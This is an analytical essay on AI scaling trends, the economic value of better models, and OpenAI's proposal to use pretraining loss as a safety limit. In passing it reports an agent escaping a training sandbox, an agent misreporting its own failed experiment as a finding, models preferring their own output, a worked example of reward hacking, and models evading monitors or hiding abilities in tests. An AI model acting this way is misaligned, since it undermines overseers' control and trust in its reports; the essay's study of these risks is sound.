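The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow very quickly at first because it started so small. If reinforcement learning takes up 1 percent of a model's training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 percent. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Progress that looks like a new trend may therefore come from early increases that add little to total compute, while continuing the trend would require far more.

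Ord also argues that in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model learns less per unit of compute as its tasks get longer. Pretraining gives the model something to learn from in every token, but with this kind of reinforcement learning it may write tens of thousands of tokens and then receive at most one bit of information, which is whether it succeeded.

Critics of these estimates pointed out that Ord's comparisons of reasoning models with their predecessors can't cleanly separate the effects of the pretrained model, the post-training and the test settings. They also argued that the extra compute used for long reasoning may be temporary. A developer can have a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model to produce them with less compute.

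*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) raises a different problem for extrapolating from o1. It fits S-curves instead of straight lines to experiments that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, and finds that the training method affects both how efficiently a model improves and where it levels off. That makes one company's 2024 chart, based on methods that developers have since replaced, weak evidence about newer methods. But S-curves level off, so the finding doesn't guarantee endless gains.

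Ord's slopes may well be right for o1 and still be little guide to 2026. The claim about costs is more robust, because developers can scale up reinforcement learning from a negligible expense only once.

### Does a longer task cost more per hour?

METR measures time horizons without a fixed limit on what an attempt may cost. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2026), Ord found signs that the cost per hour of human work replaced was rising for the most capable agents, though the data were limited. This hourly cost would stay the same if a task twice as long cost twice as much.

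If the cost of the longest feasible task triples every time its length doubles, the cost per hour of human work rises by half with each doubling. At the 3.5-month doubling time that METR measured for recent models, that hourly cost would quadruple in a year. An agent that cost $5 per hour of human work would cost $80 after two years and $320 after three. The time horizon would still correctly measure which tasks agents can do, but it would be a poor guide to whether anyone would pay for them.

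But prices are falling 13-fold a year, so last year's longest task soon becomes cheap even if this year's is expensive. The supply of inference is also growing quickly. Li calculates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, which suggests that the hardware is getting better suited to the work. A chart of time horizons at a fixed hourly cost would show how much of the trend comes from better models and how much from higher spending.

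### If investors pull back

Companies pay for compute out of revenue, existing profits and outside funding. Epoch AI notes that capital spending already uses up most of the big cloud companies' operating profits, and that this spending is not guaranteed to keep growing rapidly beyond 2026.

A fall in investment would take time to affect the models, because companies would probably finish many of the data centers they had started. It would then bring the end of input growth that the case for a plateau requires, but that case would still lack an argument that algorithms must stop improving too. Of the three readings of the loss curve, the fall would most weaken forecasts of steady progress, which assume that investment keeps growing exponentially. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, Aschenbrenner's trend of half an order of magnitude a year would drop to less than a fifth of an order of magnitude.

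If growth in compute slowed, people who think the last small gains matter most would expect a longer wait. Under the 2022 formula, without better algorithms, cutting the loss above the floor to a tenth would take 9 to 11 years if compute grew fourfold a year and 32 to 37 years if it grew 1.5-fold. If algorithms also improved threefold each year, it would take 9 to 10 years at the slower rate. Agents could also become more reliable without any fall in loss, as they did when developers taught them to reason.

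Companies may also choose to slow down. According to 机器之心, Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A six-week delay hardly affects a trend measured over years, but a long delay would have the same effect on the loss curve as a chip shortage.

### Can AI researchers replace more hardware?

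If AI systems did the research that improves AI, algorithms might advance fast enough to make up for slower growth in hardware. The best evidence that this has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. AI was mainly helping human researchers and could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

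Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public scores also fit nostalgebraist's alternative explanation, that Anthropic was late to large-scale reinforcement learning.

If METR is right, AI must speed up researchers more than it speeds up progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, the gain in labor has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. Researchers make the easiest discoveries first, so sustaining the pace takes even more labor, and Cotra estimates the gain at about tenfold. Anthropic staff informally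 estimated twelvefold.

The objection from experiments begins with the same reasoning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 · research compute^0.45

Speeding up progress 2.5-fold takes 5.3 times the labor if research compute stays on its old path, but only three times if that compute also doubles. A company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy more compute. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80 percent to less than half. The extra compute is for experiments, so this is compatible with METR's finding about training runs. It also fits Anthropic's rapidly growing compute bill and relatively small models.

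Whether automated research could keep accelerating with fixed hardware depends on a number that Davidson calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In a simple version of the model, AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the research effort. Each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. For example, each doubling takes about 30 percent less time if r is 2, and twice as long if r is 0.5.

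If experimental compute stays fixed, the threshold that r has to exceed rises from 1 to about 1.8, because with Tadepalli's exponents, doubling the labor multiplies the research effort by only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. But better algorithms can also reduce the compute that experiments need. A test that needed a thousand chips may need only five hundred a year later. If that applied to every experiment, the threshold would return to 1.

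It may not apply to the experiments that matter most. In Davidson's example, a researcher who tested mixture of experts at 10^20 operations would see a saving of only a tenth and might drop the idea. The fourfold saving appears only in runs 100,000 times as large. Automated researchers could think of such ideas much faster than people, but without large experiments they would have trouble telling which were worth using.

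## Whether better scores turn into economic value

A forecaster who knows how well a future model will score on tests still has to estimate the economic value of those scores. Optimists and pessimists disagree more about this than about the scaling laws. Toby Ord allows that impact might grow much faster than accuracy, and Sam Altman is confident that it does. Neither gives a figure, but the 2020 scaling law can be used to calculate how fast value would have to grow.

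### The break-even exponent

Take Ord's measure of accuracy, a, which grows as compute to the power 0.05, and suppose that a model's value V grows as accuracy to some power g. Then

V ∝ a^g ∝ C^(0.05g)

Value grows in proportion to compute only when 0.05g equals 1, which means g is 20. Each additional unit of compute then adds the same value at any scale. The table shows the effect of using ten times the compute, which raises accuracy by 12 percent.

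| g | Value is multiplied by | Value per unit of compute is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 |
| 30 | 32 | 3.2 |

With an exponent of 20, a model that is 1 percent more accurate has to be worth 22 percent more, and one that is 10 percent more accurate almost seven times as much. Ord notes in the essay for Forethought that if returns did grow faster than compute, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

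If accuracy is instead defined as the reciprocal of the loss above the floor, the 2022 formula gives a break-even g of about 6. This doesn't make developers better off, because value still has to grow as fast as compute.

Cheaper progress does help them. According to the Epoch AI figures above, the cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold a year, while the compute used grows fivefold. With a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, effective compute grows 15-fold. Value has to grow only 3.5-fold a year to keep up with cost, so a g of about 9 is enough.

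Scaling can also stay profitable for a long time despite falling returns. Suppose a model is worth 100 times what it cost and g is 10, so that value grows as the square root of compute. If chips and algorithms stay the same, the developer can increase compute 10,000-fold before the cost equals the value, though profit peaks at a 2,500-fold increase.

### What super-exponential value adds

Altman's *Three Observations* uses a logarithmic scale for intelligence. On that scale, value that grows as a fixed power of accuracy is only exponential, even if the power, g, is 20 or 30. For value to be super-exponential, g must keep rising as models improve. It must then pass 20 at some point, and returns get better from there.

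Investors would still need to know when value catches up with the growth in compute. Suppose successive tenfold increases in compute multiply value by 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. After three increases, a unit of compute produces about 6 percent of the value it produced at the start. It doesn't regain its original level until the sixth, when compute has grown a millionfold. A developer that correctly predicted super-exponential growth in value could still go bankrupt before then.

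A straight line on a chart of loss can't show what g is now or whether it is rising, because the slope gives only the exponent of 0.05. If one forecaster believes g is 10 and another believes it is 30, they can agree on every point of the loss curve, yet the first will expect a hundredfold increase in compute to multiply value by 10 and the second will expect it to multiply value by 1,000.

### Why value might rise steeply

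One reason to expect a high g is that a job isn't fully automated until its last step is. If AI takes over a share s of the time a job requires, a worker who does the rest can produce 1/(1 − s) times as much. Output per worker doubles when AI does half the work, rises tenfold at 90 percent and a hundredfold at 99 percent, and at 100 percent the job no longer requires a worker.

The value of automating 99 percent of the work instead of 90 percent depends on demand. If customers want no more of the work than before, the improvement saves the employer only another 9 percent of the original wage bill. If they would buy ten times as much at a lower price, the improvement is worth far more.

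*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a small case of this threshold. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from a test of whether models could do its staff's work, because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. If a person has to find and fix the mistakes in every chart, much of the saving disappears.

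Tasks cross their thresholds at different times, so a change that is abrupt for one worker can be gradual for the economy. Consistent with this, MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* (2026) describes research that found AI improving broadly across workplace tasks, without sudden shocks.

Value could also rise steeply if customers all wanted the best model, because a small lead would then win most of the market. The evidence from 2026 is mostly against this. Landymore (2026), in *Nobody Wants Anthropic's Best AI Model Anymore*, reported in August that spending on Anthropic's flagship was leveling off because customers found cheaper models good enough. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, agree that Claude Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many tasks, but expect the best models to matter greatly in a few fields, such as chip design and quantitative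 trading. A trading firm, for example, may pay a great deal to be slightly better than its rivals.

The third reason is that models can be copied. A company that hires a thousand lawyers needs a thousand people who each spent years training, but a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. Stewart reports Epoch AI's upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models. Even a small improvement is valuable when so many copies share it. But rival developers can copy their own models just as cheaply, and most of the value may then go to customers because of competition.

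### "AI as Normal Technology"

The best-known argument that economic value will lag behind better scores is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they think it will spread through the economy as electricity did, over a long time and through many separate decisions. They still expect its effects to be on the scale of the industrial revolution.

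*AI as Normal Technology* divides the process of getting economic value from AI into three stages, which are invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from the law review site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool en masse. The stages have different timescales, and faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the others. Benchmarks mostly measure invention. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan writes, "Model evaluation doesn't tell us if products are useful".

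Narayanan and Kapoor made part of this argument in 2024 in their newsletter, now also called AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that capability was "no longer the barrier to adoption", since existing models could already support many applications that nobody was building or using, partly because of cost. Cost was especially limiting for agents, which might call a model tens or hundreds of times to finish one task. Prices have fallen sharply since then, so cost now explains less of the delay.

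Software alone also cannot do some work. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Anthropic's newest model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But he points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

The main reply comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will start improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make any list of things AI can't do irrelevant. Narayanan accepts part of this. In a July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement. But he also argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

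The reply is strongest where AI companies are their own customers. A developer can train a model, build a research tool on it and give the tool to its own staff without persuading any outside firm to adopt it. If AI research is the use that matters most, slow diffusion elsewhere does little to stop the loop from starting. Very capable agents could also do much of the work of adoption, such as connecting a model to a company's old software.

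The argument is weaker on what happens after a highly capable model exists. Factories would still take time to build, and regulators would still take time to approve new drugs. The research loop also needs chips, and much of the money for them has to come from customers or from investors who expect customers. Slow adoption by law firms and hospitals could therefore slow the research too.

### What more compute does for a worker

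The most direct measurements of g come from two experiments by Ali Merali, an economist at Yale. In the earlier one, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks using one of 13 language models or no AI. Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute made translators 12.3 percent faster and raised their earnings per minute by 16.1 percent. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as skilled ones.

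The later experiment, in Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), covered more complex work. Merali recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, such as revising a financial report or analyzing a statistical test. Each person worked with one of 13 models or without AI. They earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an expert rated it at least 5 out of 7.

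Having any model raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, but having a better one helped much less. Each year of progress in models cut the time per task by about 8 percent, and each tenfold increase in compute cut it by about 6 percent. The compute estimate has a p-value of 0.31, so the data are compatible with effects ranging from roughly 16 percent less time to 6 percent more.

Taken at face value, the results of the translation experiment show earnings per minute growing as compute to the power 0.065, which makes g about 1.3. In the later experiment, work done per hour grew as compute to the power 0.026, which makes g about 0.5. Both values are far below 20. But the experiments measured how much a better model helps one person with a fixed, short task. A developer's revenue can also grow because more people use the model or because it can do jobs that earlier models couldn't.

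Merali's results on quality suggest that people can keep better models from producing better work. When the models did the analysis and writing tasks alone, their grades rose by about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged more than 6 out of 7. People averaged 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whether their model was weak or strong. They improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse, even though submitting a strong model's draft unchanged would usually have earned them the bonus.

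An employer could therefore get a sudden gain in quality by letting the best models work alone, even if loss fell no further. This might not work on longer jobs. On tasks requiring several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, AI assistance raised total earnings by only $0.34 a minute, compared with $1.58 on analysis and writing. The models in the experiment had only a chat window, so this result is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

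### Models on real jobs

Other tests measure how well models produce finished work. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) compares their output with that of professionals in 44 occupations. In the first results, the best model's work was at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from the same year, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent could automate only 2.5 percent of the projects, and nearly half the failures were work below a professional standard.

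These results are too old to describe current models, but a forecaster who translated the scores into economic value would have got very different answers from the two tests. GDPval consists of well-specified tasks, while a freelance client pays for a complete project and can reject it.

Kan and colleagues object that GDPval's fields were chosen by their share of the economy, even though AI's effects are very uneven. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields where they think the best models are most valuable. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on it in November 2026.

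That model placed well behind in Epoch AI's test of its own work, published the same month. The group had run an earlier version in October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data center research and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee, and one attempt without human help. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues still consider the tasks failed, because the group would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

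One failure shows how much the missing third can matter. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, so anyone who trusted the report would have been worse off than without it.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six recent models tested in the November round met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder to replace human reviewers with AI.

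If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points in about a month. Epoch AI still couldn't hand over any of the tasks. This fits the threshold argument, in which large gains in ability add little value until a model can do the whole job. It also fits the possibility that the last 18 percent is much harder than the rest.

### From writing code to shipping software

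Programming is the best place to look for economic effects because developers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside a programmer and agents that work alone.

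| What the developers produced | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 percent, but releases rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work that people still do between writing code and publishing it, such as reviewing changes. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If both have equal weight, an assumption made here for simplicity, the output Y of one stage is

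Y = (½ · U^−3 + ½ · H^−3)^(−1/3)

where U is the AI output that enters the stage and H is the human effort applied to it. Both start at 1. Doubling U raises Y by 21 percent. Making U infinite raises it by only 26 percent, because the reviewers can't keep up.

Under the same formula, output would double if AI also doubled what each reviewer could handle. A low estimate of AI's value today is therefore compatible with a steep rise once models can do both the writing and the review.

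More software also doesn't mean more use. The researchers looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the download site SourceForge. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, especially on Apple's and Chrome's stores, but total use of apps in their first three months hadn't risen on any of the four. More of the new apps failed to find even a modest audience, either because they weren't very good or because people need time to discover them. The data don't show which, and they exclude software that companies build for their own use, where some of the largest gains might be.

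### Revenue, profit and productivity

Ben West cited charts to Ord showing that OpenAI's compute and revenue both tripled each year. If the compute had produced the revenue, g would be almost exactly 20, but Ord thought it more likely that the revenue had paid for the compute. That estimate also leaves out better algorithms. If they also tripled what each unit of compute could do every year, effective compute grew ninefold a year while revenue tripled, and g would be only 10.

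Revenue is also a poor measure of how much people use AI. Stewart reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. But the price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year, so customers would have to buy about 13 times as much each year to keep developers' revenue from falling.

Hong and colleagues describe a "productivity paradox" in which AI beats people on more and more benchmarks, but its economic impact seems to be growing more slowly. They think the benchmarks partly explain this, because many cover only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

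Merali nevertheless expects AI to raise US productivity by about 20 percent over a decade. The forecast multiplies the share of tasks that AI can affect (19.9 percent) by labor's share of their cost (57 percent) and by an average productivity gain of 175 percent. But the method requires the cost saving instead of the productivity gain, and a worker who becomes 2.75 times as productive saves 64 percent of a task's labor cost. Using 64 percent lowers the forecast to about 7 percent. Both forecasts assume that the time per task keeps falling by 8 percent a year.

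Revenue, profit and productivity can move in different directions because they measure different people's gains. Suppose a law firm pays $5 for AI that saves $100 of a lawyer's time, and the developer spends $8 to provide it. The developer receives $5 in revenue but loses $3, and the firm is $95 better off. If a rival forces the price down to $2, the developer's revenue falls by more than half, while the lawyer saves just as much time.

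Optimists can point to fast-growing revenue, which is good evidence that customers want the product but weaker evidence that the next model will pay for itself. That depends on profit, and Gary Marcus reported in November 2026 that profits were still elusive. Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the small rise in software releases as a sign of slow diffusion, but it is a poor guide to how fast models are improving.

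## Whether loss can serve as a measure of danger

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed using the loss curve to keep AI development safe. Developers would pause at agreed levels of loss until they could show that they understood their models and could monitor them. The plan relies on one more bridging assumption, that a model's loss indicates how much harm it might do.

### OpenAI's proposal

The idea comes from Pachocki, who called for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that developers would promise not to cross a limit until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools to monitor them. One such tool would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program reads the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers would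 also agree on how to test models and would check each other's safety claims.

Loss has a practical advantage because a developer can estimate it before training a large model, whereas nobody can test a model's hacking ability until the model exists. Suppose the limit were 0.70 (Pachocki names no number). The developer could train some small models, fit a scaling law and see whether the planned run would end below 0.70. Gadre and colleagues forecast losses to within 0.7 percent, or about 0.005 at a loss of 0.70.

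OpenAI might reach the limit quickly. At its pace before 2026, its loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. At its pace since then, that would take less than five months, and the safety work would have to keep up.

The record also supports watching loss. Lorica notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Stanciuc lists abilities that appeared as loss fell, first fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open problems in mathematics. But people matched these abilities to levels of loss after they appeared, which is much easier than doing it in advance.

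Pachocki admits several weaknesses in using loss as a measure of danger, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve a model's answers without lowering its loss. OpenAI has little held-out text to test on, and Pachocki does not know where the floor for loss is or which abilities the next fall in loss will bring. He also thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, which would leave little time to agree on a number.

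On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar proposal for superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes its two principles. Limits on how far AI may exceed human ability can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

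They argue that the rules have to be shared, or cautious companies will fall behind. OpenAI says one of its agents got out of a training sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) in September. The company then temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

The statement doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short comment that borrows OpenAI's title, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That describes the text fairly, since a company that sets its own limit and judges its own safeguards can always let itself continue. But researchers can test whether monitoring works, so the condition could become real if developers agreed in advance on what counts as failure.

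Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the published figures and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". Mowshowitz, who quotes her, also finds perplexity highly useful but says it misses at least half the picture because it covers only pretraining. He wants every leading developer to publish its scores. Outsiders may not yet be able to compare them across companies, but he says the change between a company's successive models matters most at first.

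That is enough for tracking progress, but a shared limit requires companies to measure loss the same way. If each company used its own code and its own tokenizer, a limit of 0.70 would be stricter for some than for others. They could all measure loss on the same text and report it per character, but they would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网科技, 2026) explains them.

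Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. This is a strong objection to a limit based on loss alone. Pachocki also wants "other measurements", and a test of the finished model could have caught o3. But for models that owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, judging danger would then depend mostly on those other measurements.

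Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily game the measure by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. For example, it could multiply all the model's probabilities by 0.95 and assign the spare 5 percent to a nonsense token that never appears in the test text. This would raise the loss on every real token by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then score 0.74 and seem well short of a limit of 0.70. It would still rank the real tokens in the same order, and the developer could remove the nonsense token before post-training.

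An inspector with access to the model would catch that trick, but would have more trouble catching a developer that left most code out of pretraining, reported a poor loss on code, and taught the model to program later. Loss has been a reliable measure partly because developers have had little reason to make it look worse than it is, and a limit would give them a reason to do so.

The last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this carries a greater risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, which are simulated tasks its models practice on. According to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic said that flawed environments were one cause of some recent incidents.

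Suppose a model succeeds in 30 percent of its honest attempts at a task, but a bug lets it fake success in 90 percent of the attempts in which it cheats. At first it cheats in only 1 percent of its attempts. If each round of training makes each approach more common in proportion to how often it earns the reward, the odds of cheating triple every round. After five rounds, the model cheats in 71 percent of its attempts. The loss measured at the end of pretraining would not reflect this change.

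Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. If developers could find and remove the pressures that produce misaligned traits, a shift toward reinforcement learning would be less worrying.

A cap would also give companies time to find better ways to train models, as Lorica notes in summarizing Anthropic's reply. If a company made its training three times as efficient during a pause, it could resume with three times the effective compute on the same chips. Some of the progress the cap had delayed would then come all at once.

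How well a cap would work depends largely on how far reinforcement learning can go without better pretraining. If reinforcement learning mostly draws on intelligence from pretraining, as Pachocki believes, its gains at a fixed loss should eventually run out. But Ivanov's regression suggests that about half of recent progress in open-weight models happened at a fixed loss, so even a perfectly enforced cap might only slow progress for a while.

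Kaplan suggests tracking three things alongside loss: the overall ability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last reflects his main concern, avoiding "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Four days earlier, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred tests of ability but had not named a concrete alternative metric.

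These measures are closer to the danger than loss is, but they are harder to use. A developer can apply the first two only to a model that is at least partly trained, and a model that is good at evading monitors might also hide that ability during a test. METR's estimate of the research speedup at Anthropic was so uncertain that a limit set at double the pace could have been far away or long past.

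### Three steps from loss to harm

A lower loss leads to harm only if three things happen:

1. the model gains a dangerous ability;
2. the model, or someone using it, gets an opportunity to use that ability;
3. the opportunity leads to harm, which depends on what the model or its user is trying to do and on whether safeguards stop them.

The expected number of harmful incidents in a year is roughly

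attempts × share that get past safeguards × chance of success

The chance of success depends on ability, which is the only factor that loss directly bears on. Here are two invented models:

| Model | Attempts | Get past safeguards | Succeed | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, free for anyone to download | 100,000 | 50% | 1% | 500 |
| Stronger, open to a few vetted companies | 1,000 | 5% | 40% | 20 |

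The stronger model presumably has the lower loss, yet it causes far fewer incidents. Those incidents could be much worse, however, and a count doesn't measure severity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss concerns the first step. This unpredictability is a bigger problem for setting a limit than for making a forecast. In 2023, nobody would have known what loss to choose for a limit just before models became expert hackers, and it is still very hard to predict when a single ability will appear. A developer can still use loss to decide when to stop and check, which is the most defensible use of Pachocki's idea. For example, it might run a full set of safety tests every time the loss falls by 0.03, without claiming that anything in particular happens at those points.

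The opportunity to do harm depends on who can use a model, what it costs, and what tools and passwords it has. It can exist before release. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's loss chart includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. Outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access, but the model itself may have opportunities to do harm inside the company, as OpenAI's sandbox escape shows. A limit on loss could apply before training begins, while a limit that applied only at release would come too late to prevent such harm.

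The third step depends on behavior. O’Shei (2026) argues in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key" (a code that gives a program access to an online service). O’Shei would rather test in isolated environments whether an agent respects the limits on its access. Two agents built on the same pretrained model would have the same pretraining loss, but if both found the same password in a file, one might ask for permission to use it while the other might use it without asking.

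### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. A company that had planned its security upgrades around the trend would have expected such a model in about November.

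An attacker can do a lot with the first ability alone, because many organizations are slow to repair flaws that are already public. A company that updates its software every two weeks is fairly safe if a skilled person needs a month to turn a published flaw into a working attack, but not if a model can do it in a day.

The model's overall ability was also above trend. Anthropic's capability index had been rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months of progress. Most of the surprise about its hacking may therefore have been surprise about its general ability, and a developer watching the model's loss might have had some warning. Outsiders could not have gotten that warning, because Anthropic did not publish the loss curve until December. Even with the curve, they would have needed to know how much a given fall in loss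 would improve the model's hacking.

Anthropic's next steps affected opportunity and safeguards. It gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations so that they could secure their own software, which gave defenders the ability first. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The ability of such a model may have changed little in two months, but far more people could try to misuse it, and a chart of loss can't show that increase.

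### Compute limits in law

Lawmakers faced a similar problem before OpenAI published its losses, and they chose compute as their measure. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, uses the same threshold.

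Compute is easy to estimate before training and hard to hide from anyone who can see the bills, but the capability that a given amount of compute produces keeps changing. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations to train in 2025 needs only about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027. This is already a problem, since according to Sam McCandlish most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. The company still has duties under the law if it has trained even one larger model that meets the definition, but the duties that apply to individual frontier models don't cover its smaller models. The EU's lower threshold may cover most of these Claude models.

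A limit on loss wouldn't have this problem, because a better algorithm lowers the loss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally and quoted by Mowshowitz, considers perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. But a compute limit can count the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as California's does, while loss leaves out whatever those stages add.

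The laws can also work with a less reliable measure than OpenAI needs. A model that crosses a compute threshold brings its developer extra duties, such as publishing information about its risks, so a false alarm takes up some staff time, whereas one under Pachocki's plan could halt a company's most important project. The EU can also correct for missed cases, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other evidence, including its number of users, which is a rough measure of opportunity.

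### Why forecasts of danger can differ from forecasts of value

Someone who expects AI's economic value to level off can still expect the risk to rise. An employer needs a model that succeeds nearly every time, because checking and fixing its work costs money. An attacker may need only one success. If a model has a 1 percent chance of breaking into some company's network and can try 300 similar companies, the chance that at least one attempt works is

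1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

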